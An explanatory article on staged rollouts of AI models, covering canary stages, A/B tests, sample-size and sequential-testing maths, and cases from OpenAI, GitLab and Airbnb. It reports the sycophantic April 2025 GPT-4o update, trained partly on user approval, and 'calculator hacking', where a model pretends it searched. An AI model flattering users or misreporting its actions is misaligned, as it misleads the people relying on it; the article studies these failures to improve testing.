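# Staged and all-at-once rollout of new AI models to large user bases

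## What does it mean to stage the rollout of a model?

A chatbot or coding assistant is made up of the product, with its window, menus and subscriptions, and the language model that produces the answers. Users tend to see the two as one thing, but the company can change the model and leave everything else as it was, and companies often do. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four new or updated models for ChatGPT in March 2026 alone, along with the removal of one older family.

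A *rollout* is the process of moving users from one model, or one version of a model, to another. In an *all-at-once replacement*, every user gets the new model and loses the old one at practically the same time. In a *staged rollout*, successive groups of users get the new model, and after each group somebody decides whether to continue, stop or reverse. A release that reaches users over time without these decisions is gradual but not staged. For example, a company might release a model to accounts over several days because its servers need the time, when nobody would act on bad results.

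### First access, default and retirement

People use "rollout" loosely for three separate decisions. The company decides who gets the new model first. It decides when the new model becomes the *default model*, the one that answers when a user hasn't chosen a model. It also decides the date of *retirement*, when it removes the old model from the product.

OpenAI made these decisions at different times when it brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT in October 2026. Eligible paying accounts received the model gradually, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. GPT-6 replaced the menu entry named "Latest", so subscribers who had left the menu on "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically, while those who had picked the older GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. The rollout retired none of the older models in the menu. OpenAI announced separately in November that GPT-5.6 Sol would leave ChatGPT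 on 23 December, eleven weeks after GPT-6 arrived. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI's stated practice is to retire models "two generations back" to free computing capacity for newer ones.

A company can introduce a new model gradually but retire the old ones abruptly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the model as "slowly rolling out", but it removed the older models from the menu as GPT-5 arrived.

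For users who can't choose their model, the three decisions take effect together. OpenAI does not offer GPT-5.6 Luna, the small model that used to serve non-paying users, as a choice in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. When its successor reached a free account, that user got the new model, had it as the default and lost the old one at the same moment. Such a change may take days to reach everyone, but for each user the replacement happens all at once.

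### The steps, from offline tests to rollback

Companies differ in which steps they run and in who holds the power to stop, but a full staged rollout goes roughly as follows.

A staged rollout begins with offline tests, before any user is involved. The developer runs the new model on a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a synthesis of research on how AI changes software development, formalizes this step. A specification consists of an evaluation dataset, a list of measures such as accuracy, speed, cost and toxicity, and a threshold for each measure. A version is acceptable if it meets every threshold. Because the dataset is finite, a pass is only a statistical judgement, and Alenezi calls a test sound at level δ if the probability of passing a truly unacceptable version is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, an unacceptable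 version has at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing.

The team that owns the tests or an automatic check can stop the release at this point, but the company can also accept a fault found in offline testing and release the model anyway. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for its non-paying users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. The updated version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's own measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), and its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. This is a *regression*, something the old version did well and the new version does worse, and OpenAI published the evidence for it on the day of the update. The updated version still made fewer factual errors than the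 August model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Offline tests cannot fully predict how a model will behave with real users, which is Alenezi's reason for the steps that follow. In a *shadow test*, the developer sends copies of real requests to the new model and records the answers without showing them to anyone, so users risk nothing. The developer uses the test to check whether the model can handle what people actually ask at the planned speed and cost, and the engineers who run the servers can halt the process if it cannot. Because the user's next message responds to the old model's answer, a shadow test shows how the new model would have replied at each point but not how a whole conversation with it would have developed.

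The developer next releases the change to a *canary group*, a small first group of users or requests. (The name comes from the canaries miners once carried, which succumbed to gas before people did.) Real people now see the new answers for the first time, and the developer compares quality, speed and cost with the old version. This is a crude check for serious faults. An engineer on duty or an automatic alarm can stop the rollout at this stage, and the harm stays small because few people have to be moved back to the old version. The rarer the fault, the larger the group needed to detect it.

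An *A/B test* may use the same machinery to measure whether the new version is better than the old one, and by how much. The developer randomly assigns users to one version or the other over the same period and compares outcomes such as complaints, return visits or finished tasks. The results are usually mixed. For example, users may return more often but also report more wrong answers. Someone has to decide which matters more, so the person who can stop a rollout at this step is usually whoever is responsible for the product.

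If the company continues, it raises the share of users in steps, say from 5 per cent to 20 and then 50. At each step it checks whether the system can handle the heavier load and whether rarer faults appear among more people. Some faults depend more on time than on the number of users, so the company sets a *soak period*, a fixed time during which the rollout stays at one stage. The release manager can hold the percentage where it is, which is less drastic than reversing the rollout and therefore easier to decide on.

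Full release gives the new model to all remaining users. The company can still do a *rollback*, which returns users to the earlier version, if it keeps that version ready. In June 2025, OpenAI deployed a new snapshot of o4-mini, one of its smaller models, to improve the length of answers. It rolled the snapshot back after its automated monitoring found, within a week, more content flags than before.

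Returning to an old model can be difficult. Alenezi treats a running system as a bundle of code, data, data transformations, model weights, prompts and computing environment, and argues that a rollback should restore the whole bundle. A company that restores the old weights but keeps the new prompt creates a third version, which it may never have tested. Retiring a model also frees the machines that hold it. Once OpenAI has reassigned the machines that held GPT-5.6 Sol, returning to that model would be a new deployment rather than a rollback.

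### Ways to divide the users

A company can release a new model first to a random percentage of users, but other methods are more visible in the public record of ChatGPT. OpenAI often divides users by paying tier. It also divides releases by product. GPT-6.2 Sol went first to ChatGPT Work (a mode for professional tasks), Codex (the coding assistant) and the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. It reached the ordinary Chat tab about a week later, and only on four paid plans, according to unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026). OpenAI also uses region and age. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature and not a model, went to Pro subscribers in the United States aged 18 or over, according to OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу*, a Ukrainian-language copy of its release notes. A company can also let people volunteer by offering the new model in a menu.

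All of these limit how many people a fault can reach. Only random division also gives a fair comparison, and the reason is a piece of arithmetic. When a developer compares the users who have the new model with those who still have the old one, the difference it observes is

observed difference = effect of the new model + difference that already existed between the groups.

Suppose paying users mark 2 per cent of the old model's answers as bad and free users mark 4 per cent. The company gives a new model to paying users only, and their rate rises to 3 per cent. A comparison between the tiers favours the new model, 3 per cent against 4, although it raised paying users' rate by half. Assigning users to the models at random removes this bias on average, because each group then has a similar mix of paying and free users, heavy and light users, and programmers and schoolchildren. Chance differences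 remain, but they shrink as the groups grow.

Volunteers are the worst group to compare with other users, because they differ from them before the comparison begins. Volunteers who dislike the new model also switch back, so the remaining group looks happier over time.

The obvious fix is to compare the same paying users before and after the change. This removes the difference between tiers, but school terms, news events, and anything else the company launched that week can also affect the results. The comparison is weaker than an A/B test, though it is often good enough to detect a large, sudden fault.

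### How a server keeps a user on one version

To divide users at random, the server needs a rule that gives the same answer each time a person returns. A common method uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any text into a number with no visible pattern. The server joins the account's identifier to the name of the rollout, computes the hash and takes the remainder after division by 100. Suppose the remainder for one account is 37. At 5 per cent, only accounts with numbers from 0 to 4 get the new model, so this account stays on the old one. It switches by the time the rollout reaches 50 per cent, which covers numbers 0 to 49, and keeps the new model at every higher percentage because its number never changes. To roll back, the company sets the percentage to zero. Using a new name for the next rollout reshuffles the numbers, so that the same people do not always go first.

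The server could instead choose a model at random for each request. This works well enough for isolated requests, but in a chat, a person might get an answer from one model and the follow-up from another, and it would be unclear which model a complaint or rating was about. Visitors who have not logged in are harder to keep on the same model, because the server identifies them only by a browser cookie and treats them as new users if they clear it.

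### GPT-6 in ChatGPT, October 2026

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 in ChatGPT's Chat tab on 7 October 2026, starting with the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. The Indian Express reported that users of Free and of Go, a low-priced plan, were to follow on 8 October. OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Paying users received GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go users received the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. (OpenAI's help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go in November, but those users almost certainly had GPT-6 Luna, given the safety document for that model that Infobae describes.) Access for Enterprise accounts also depended on their administrators' settings, as The Free Press Journal noted. OpenAI had already split models by plan in August, when *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an updated Sol for Plus and Pro and a different default, Luna,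 for Free.

A one-day gap between groups can serve as a test for some faults. Both groups received Intelligent UI, a feature that lets ChatGPT build charts, forms and buttons into its answers. A day with paying users would show whether it crashed browsers or overloaded servers. If it did, OpenAI could have postponed the release to the second group.

The day was a very weak test of the model, though. Free and Go users were about to get Luna, and a day of Sol's answers is weak evidence about Luna's. The paying users were not a random sample of users. Faults that build up over weeks of use cannot appear in a day, and even the o4-mini fault, which automatic monitoring caught, took days to come to light. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers* shows that OpenAI had announced both dates together, so the plan was to continue unless something went visibly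 wrong. And because the model and Intelligent UI arrived together, either could have caused a change in users' behaviour.

The gap looks much more like a way to spread server load. Accounts within the second group also received Luna at different times, according to *Бесплатный ChatGPT прокачали* (2026), a Russian news report. That would be equally consistent with a release to a random percentage of accounts while someone monitored the results and with a release limited by server capacity. OpenAI tells paying users on its help page that if they cannot find GPT-6, it may not have reached their account yet, but it does not give the order in which accounts receive the model or any condition for halting the rollout.

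The earlier release of Sol and Luna in Work, Codex and the API is a better candidate for a real test. Search Engine Journal reports that both models had been running there since 22 September, which gave OpenAI fifteen days of real requests before either reached the Chat tab. That is enough time for many technical faults to surface. But people who use a coding assistant or build software on the API ask for different things from people who come to talk, so faults of tone or bad personal advice would have had few chances to show.

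### GitLab's code suggestions

GitLab is a smaller case, but it is easier to examine in full because the company has published its procedure. It runs a platform where programmers store and review code, and its Code Suggestions feature proposes code as they type. GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* requires a written plan for each new model and puts the model behind a feature flag, a software switch that can turn something on for only some users. Before turning it on, staff check that the model's provider can handle the volume of requests.

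GitLab recommends giving a new model first to the team that builds the feature and other interested colleagues, who know the current models well enough to compare its speed and correctness with theirs. This step is optional, but the next one, releasing the model to all GitLab staff, is required. The larger volume of requests helps GitLab find out whether it must raise its quota with the provider, whether the suggestions need extra clean-up before users see them, and whether the provider has bugs to fix. These questions are more about operations than quality, so staff can answer them even though they aren't a representative sample of GitLab's customers.

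GitLab may use a second flag to exempt customers who cannot switch in time, and prefers to set it before the general release. The exemption delays the change for them but does not set how long the old model will stay available. For everyone else, GitLab recommends a rollout by "percentage of actors", where an actor is the unit the flag checks, such as a user. It also permits a release to all users at once.

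The guide gives no rule for choosing between the two, and it sets no percentages, soak periods or thresholds for stopping, though an individual plan may. That freedom is easier to defend for code suggestions than for a chatbot, because a suggestion is short, the programmer sees it before accepting it, and GitLab can turn the flag off again. GitLab also gives the new model to its whole staff before any customer, so the rollout is staged even when it switches all customers at once.

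## How does a small first stage reveal faults, and how large must it be?

Suppose a new model has a fault that occurs in a fraction p of uses. A single use avoids the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent uses all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The chance of seeing a fault at least once reaches 95 per cent when the number of uses, n, is about 3/p, where p is the chance that the fault occurs in any one use. For a one-in-a-thousand fault, that is about 3,000 uses. Conversely, if 3,000 uses pass without the fault, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below one in a thousand, though the fault may still exist.

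With 1.2 billion weekly users, a 1 per cent stage of ChatGPT would hold 12 million people. If a fault affects one user in a million each week, OpenAI should expect 12 cases a week in that stage. A 0.01 per cent stage would hold 120,000 people, with 0.12 expected cases a week, so OpenAI would have only about an 11 per cent chance of seeing even one in the first week. At full release, the same fault would affect about 1,200 users a week.

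All this assumes that somebody recognizes the fault when it occurs. Software can count crashes, but a wrong drug dose looks much like a right one. If the developer learns of only one case in ten, it will hear about roughly one of the 12 cases in the larger stage, and it will need ten times as many users for the same confidence.

### Detecting a change in a rate

Often a new model makes an old kind of mistake more frequently. Users already gave some of the old model's answers a thumbs-down, so one more thumbs-down means nothing by itself. The developer has to compare rates, and the number of users needed in each group is roughly

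n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p)/δ²,

where p is the average of the two rates and δ is the difference between them. A test of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of δ (its *power*), and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

The 16 comes from the size of chance variation. The difference in rates between two groups of n users has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/n). The test flags a difference of at least 1.96 standard deviations, and the true difference must be 0.84 standard deviations larger than that for the test to flag it four times in five. The total is 2.8 standard deviations, and solving for n squares the 2.8 and multiplies it by the 2 in the formula, which gives about 16.

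| Change in the share of users affected | Users needed per group |
|---|---|
| 2.0% to 4.0% | 1,200 |
| 2.0% to 2.5% | 14,000 |
| 2.0% to 2.2% | 82,000 |
| 2.0% to 2.1% | 321,000 |
| 1 in a million to 2 in a million | 24 million |

About 150 users are enough to see one thumbs-down at a rate of 2 per cent, but detecting a rise of a tenth in that rate takes 82,000 users in each group. In the last row, a stage of 12 million people would very probably show a one-in-a-million fault but would be too small to show reliably that its rate had doubled.

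These numbers count only the kind of users the fault affects. If the new model is worse only in Portuguese, the developer needs 82,000 Portuguese speakers per group, so the stage must be much larger.

### Why the control group must run at the same time

In a before-and-after comparison, ordinary variation in the rates can hide or mimic the effect of a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between successive models. The largest changes came between models, and OpenAI adjusted its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) along the way, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Still, a modest rise after a switch is poor evidence against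 the new model if rises of that size also happen without a switch.

A control group run at the same time as the test group goes through the same outside events. An ordinary busy evening, for example, may push errors past a fixed limit, but it raises them in both groups. For faults that develop slowly or depend on traffic, KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, therefore prefer comparison with unchanged servers to fixed limits.

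The control group should also grow in step with the test group. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a method from Uber. In its example plan, the new feature goes to 1, 5, 20, 50 and then 100 per cent of users over five days. On the first four days, a control group of equal size keeps the old version, and the analysis excludes any remaining users.

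Including those people can reverse the result. Suppose a service has a million users a day, and its new model draws fewer complaints than the old one every day. On Friday 1.8 per cent of the new model's users complain, against 2 per cent of the old model's. On Saturday, when complaints are higher for both, the rates are 3.6 and 4 per cent. The company gives the new model to 1 per cent of users on Friday and 50 per cent on Saturday. Over both days combined, the new model's complaint rate is 3.56 per cent and the old one's is only 2.67 per cent, because nearly all the new model's users had it on Saturday. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the company instead compares the new model's users with an equal number of old-model users each day, the old model's combined rate is 3.96 per cent, and the new model again has the lower rate.

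In Uber's plan, the control group disappears on day five. If a fault first appears at full release, the company can only compare data from before and after the release, unless it keeps a few users on the old version for longer.

### Looking at the results more than once

The formula for n assumes that the developer looks at the results once, at the end. During a rollout, developers look repeatedly, and they should, because a serious fault calls for immediate action. But each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced looks at accumulating data, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has an actual rate of about 19 per cent. With unlimited looks, the rate approaches 100 per cent, according to *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016).

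*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation in which survey respondents chose between options at random, so there was no effect to find. When applied after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th, an ordinary test raised false alarms far more often than 5 per cent of the time. The false-alarm rate of a test designed for repeated checks stayed below 5 per cent throughout.

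Such *sequential tests* demand stronger evidence at every look. Uber's version calculates how much better the data fit a range of possible differences than no difference at all. If there is truly no difference, this ratio averages 1 however long the test runs, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. The developer can therefore check every hour and raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. Zhao, Liu and Deb express the same rule as an interval around the observed difference:

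± √[ (V(V + τ)/τ) · (2 ln(1/α) + ln((V + τ)/V)) ].

V is the variance of the observed difference, which shrinks as data arrive; τ reflects how large a difference the designer considers plausible; and α is the permitted false-alarm rate. With α at 0.05, the interval extends at least 3 standard errors to each side, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. Reaching the same precision takes about 2.4 times as many users, but the developer can stop early when a fault is large. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) set out this approach for A/B tests. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) report in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* that Adobe added a related method to its commercial testing service.

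Sequential tests do not fix the mistake of counting messages as if each came from a different person. This mistake is especially easy to make with a chatbot, where one annoyed user can send fifty messages. Zhao, Liu and Deb used Uber's data to run a sequential test hourly for a week on two groups with the same version. The test treated every observation as independent and raised too many false alarms. They brought false alarms below 5 per cent by dividing users into ten parts and measuring how much the result changed when they left out each part in turn.

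### Setting the stopping rules

A company should decide what would stop the rollout before it sees any results, because people who want the launch can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result afterwards. In the thumbs-down example, the company might roll back if the sequential interval for the difference is entirely above zero, and continue only if seven days have passed and the interval is entirely below 0.2 percentage points. Otherwise, it would keep the rollout at its current stage.

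The rule for expanding a rollout matters as much as the rule for stopping it, because the smallest stages will rarely trigger an alarm. Zhao, Liu and Deb compare three ways to decide when to enlarge a stage. A time-based schedule moves on after a fixed period. A power-based schedule aims to include enough users to detect a difference the developer chose in advance. A risk-based schedule uses the data so far to estimate the risk of expanding, then sets the next step by how much risk the company will accept. Time-based schedules are the easiest to explain, but a day without an alarm is reassuring only if the group was large enough to trigger one. Google and LinkedIn have also published ramp-up algorithms, according to the survey *Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation* (2021).

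Some faults justify stopping a rollout after a single confirmed case, without a statistical test. One example is a chatbot showing one user another user's conversation.

A rule can also stop too many rollouts. A company that watches 20 independent measures, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm on a good model. KL and colleagues report that engineers at Meta stopped investigating checks that often fired for no reason. The company let the owners of each service replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data to see which real incidents it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. Owners can also skip a check at the smallest stages, where there is too little data for the result to mean much. With these and other changes, false positives fell from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent in a year. When a check fails, most of Meta's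 systems roll back automatically, and some pause and call an engineer.

In some experiments, a canary stage has done more harm than good. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested update policies for conventional prediction models on 13 data streams. When retraining counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the overall result on 11 of the 13. The measure weights all wrong predictions equally, so we can learn little from it about a chatbot whose worst answers do far more damage than its ordinary ones. The result still illustrates that users lose something when a better model is held back.

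### Airbnb's support assistant

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Airbnb's replacement of its customer-support assistant in early 2026, an unusually well-documented staged rollout. The old system used one large language model to decide what to do and write the reply, while the new one, called Dynamic Response, uses a large model for the decision and a smaller one for the reply.

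Airbnb set its launch conditions in advance. At most 1 per cent of responses could be bad, at least 90 per cent had to be correct, and nine in ten had to arrive within 10 seconds, with further limits on unsupported claims and wrongly offered actions. The company began with a shadow test on about 1,000 replayed turns of conversation. The new system offered customers no invented actions, whereas the old one had done so in 2.14 per cent of cases. But its style score was lower, at 68.5 compared with 76.2, and it repeated itself more. Airbnb accepted those regressions and left them to be improved later.

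Before Airbnb widened the release, 28 people reviewed 1,173 conversations. One development version passed the tests for whether its answers were correct and supported by the sources, but it failed an internal risk check, and Airbnb did not let it go further. This shows that the check could stop a version, which a published list of thresholds alone would not show.

Airbnb ran a small canary with immediate fallback, then a randomized 5 per cent stage. By the last day of that stage, 5 March, 1,346 users were on the new system and 1,328 on the old. The share of responses that offered to connect the customer to a human fell from 9.56 to 2.49 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval for the change of −8.1 to −5.8 points. Airbnb checked that this drop didn't come from denying people help, and found that the share of cases that actually went to a human barely moved, from 8.56 to 8.20 per cent.

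The same stage was too small to show whether customers solved more problems without a human, which was a more important question. The estimated gain was 5.1 points, but the interval ran from −2 to +12. In a longer and larger test, with about 139,000 sessions per group, the gain was about 1.8 points and clearly distinguishable from zero. The two estimates use different units of analysis, so they are not exactly comparable. By the sample-size formula, detecting a change of 1.8 points can require up to about 12,000 independent observations per group, and Airbnb had about 1,300 users in the early stage.

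Even the larger test covered only English, Spanish and French. Users of German, Japanese, Thai and four other languages stayed with an older bot, so the test gave Airbnb no evidence of how the new system would work for them. Most categories of dangerous conversation each made up well under 0.1 per cent of turns, too few to estimate how often the assistant failed to call a human. Airbnb handled these by automatically sending sensitive topics to people, regardless of the model's output. It then expanded the rollout by region and language and kept the old system available for rollback.

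### Predicting rare behaviour from small samples

A developer might still be able to predict a fault that is too rare to appear in a first stage. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a query that produces a harmful answer once in 500 attempts will almost always look safe if the tester tries it only once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

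Across n queries with different elicitation probabilities, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which is the formula at the start of this section with a separate p for each query. The few most dangerous queries often supply most of the risk, and a larger deployment will contain worse ones than the test did. To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. They find that these scores rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they extend the line to the size of the deployment.

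Researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to separate a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to set a precise threshold. The method assumes that later queries resemble earlier ones, but attackers change their wording when something fails. The experiments also forecast risk for at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set contained, while a large chatbot may answer billions.

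Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more direct approach. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last answer and had the new model write another. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in the new answers with the rate after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, where the method could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for the prompts.

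Predicting the rates was harder. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same, although it did better on most behaviours that changed substantially. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can probably reduce.

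The 3/p rule also applies to simulation. OpenAI says it cannot expect to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages this way. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Researchers are looking for ways to make a model produce its rare failures on demand, but *PosteriorBench* (2026) found that no earlier training method it tested beat a simple baseline that collects real examples by ordinary sampling and then trains on them. This baseline is hard to use for the rarest faults because ordinary sampling seldom produces examples of them.

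### What a small stage cannot show

Some faults will escape a first stage of any size because they depend on something other than the number of users. The clearest case is harm that builds over weeks, such as a growing reliance on a chatbot's bad advice. Only a longer soak period can reveal it, which delays the release for everyone else. Server faults can also take time to appear; KL and colleagues describe some that become visible only after hours of accumulated traffic.

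Other faults appear only under full load. Suppose a new model needs 30 per cent more computing per answer and the company's servers are 80 per cent busy. At a 1 per cent stage the load rises only to 80.24 per cent, which nobody notices. At full release it would reach 104 per cent, and answers would slow down or fail. The company can predict this problem by measuring how much computing each answer uses, but it may not know in advance which database or outside service will fail first. Tests with simulated customers will not reveal this either. Nubank, a digital bank, screens its support agents with simulated conversations, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that these caught failed tool calls and other regressions. But the simulation replaces tools that change anything with imitations, so it does not test delays or the behaviour of the systems behind those tools.

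Whether a small first stage reveals misuse depends on who is in it. If 50 people in the whole user base are both able and willing to use a new model for crime, a random 1 per cent stage has a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. After full release they all have access, and one who finds a method can share it with the rest. A first stage with no sign of misuse is therefore weak evidence that none will follow, and the company needs testers who deliberately attack the model.

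Finally, a stage can miss a fault that appears thousands of times if nobody measures it. Adding users only makes the existing measures more precise. When OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small group of users in April 2025, for example, it had no launch measure for flattery. Open-ended auditing helps somewhat. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through simulated answers, without a prepared list of faults, would have uncovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but this is one success with a fairly common fault.

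## Why did testing on a few users miss the flattering GPT-4o update?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users even when that made its answers less honest or sensible. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone, and those users seemed to like it.

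### The review before launch

OpenAI checked the update in four ways, starting with offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, including those for behaviour, but none of these evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

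OpenAI could block a launch if a model failed its safety evaluations, and the update must have passed them, since OpenAI released it. But those evaluations mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with an attack. Sycophancy can do harm without a malicious user, usually to the person asking for advice. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It had some tests for deception and invented facts, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

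Experienced staff also talked with the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some worried about a change in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results favoured the update. OpenAI gave more weight to these results than to the testers' unease and launched the update.

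The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own, called launching despite testers' unease the biggest mistake. OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong call. That is easier to see afterwards, because testers may also feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in twenty has a serious personality fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of the faulty updates and 30 per cent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would feel uneasy about 40 faulty ones and 285 good ones, so each of these updates would have about a one-in-eight chance of being faulty. That chance is too low to justify cancelling them all, but high enough to justify finding out before launch what the testers had noticed. Trying a few dozen prompts in which the user proposes a bad idea might have been enough to do so.

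### From release to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It did not announce the update, because it expected users to find the change subtle. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Staff spent the next two days monitoring usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly, since this alters a model's behaviour without retraining. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

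Everyone on GPT-4o had the flattering model for about two days before the first fix, and the earliest recipients may have had it for up to five days before the rollback reached them. OpenAI had kept the old version and could restore it, which limited the damage. But it had expanded the update from a small test to all its users in two days, without pausing at any intermediate size to watch for problems.

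### Why users' approval was a misleading measure

The sycophantic model did well in the A/B test partly because OpenAI had trained it on the same kind of approval the test measured.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a weighted combination of *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or helpful. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never trained on these ratings before, but it may have. OpenAI's first account describes user ratings as an ordinary part of training, and its second calls the April signal "additional".

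A small example shows how such a signal can change what a model learns. Let the total reward for an answer be

reward = (1 − w) · primary signal + w · approval,

where w is the weight on approval. Suppose a user plans to quit a job to sell an untested invention. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer earns the higher reward as long as w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery.

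The example also shows how two changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and each change raises it by 0.15. Either change alone brings w to 0.35, and the candid answer still scores higher. Both together bring it to 0.5, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. OpenAI gave a similar account of the real update. It had separately tested changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial. It believes that, combined, they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the fault came from that signal alone.

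If OpenAI tested the flattering model against the candid one by asking users which answers they liked, the flattering model would win, 0.9 to 0.5. Testing more users would only make OpenAI more confident in the wrong choice.

The other two measures in OpenAI's test were only partly independent of the thumbs ratings. People who compare two answers side by side are also choosing what they like. Bad advice can eventually reduce usage, but flattery may increase it in the meantime. To check a model trained on approval, a developer needs at least one measure that flattery cannot raise. For example, the developer could ask the model to assess the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and see whether the user's version gets a better assessment.

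### Would a two-week rollout have caught it?

Users approved of the model in the test, but many complained after the launch. This may be partly because they enjoyed being praised a few times and tired of it later. OpenAI leans towards this explanation, saying that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If this is right, a longer test would have helped, because approval would have fallen as the novelty wore off.

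But perhaps most users mildly liked the update throughout and a minority strongly disliked it. The average rating could then stay favourable for months, and OpenAI would have to read the complaints to find the problem. Some people may also never tire of hearing that they are right, and a test of approval would miss the harm to them no matter how long it ran.

The main argument for a two-week staged rollout is that the fault became obvious quickly. After the release, users shared screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote, and OpenAI recognized the problem within two days. Suppose OpenAI had instead given the update to 1 per cent of users, then 10 per cent, then 50 per cent, for four days each, before completing the release. Even the first stage would have included about 5 million weekly users, many of whom would have used the model repeatedly.

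Complaints might not have grown in proportion to the number of users, though. Someone who gets an odd answer and then sees other people post similar ones learns that the model has changed. At a 1 per cent stage, the chance that two given friends both have the update is one in 10,000 if OpenAI assigns users independently. Most people who tried to reproduce a screenshot would fail, and the person who posted it might blame their own settings or wording. OpenAI had not announced the update, so members of the test group would not have known there was anything to compare.

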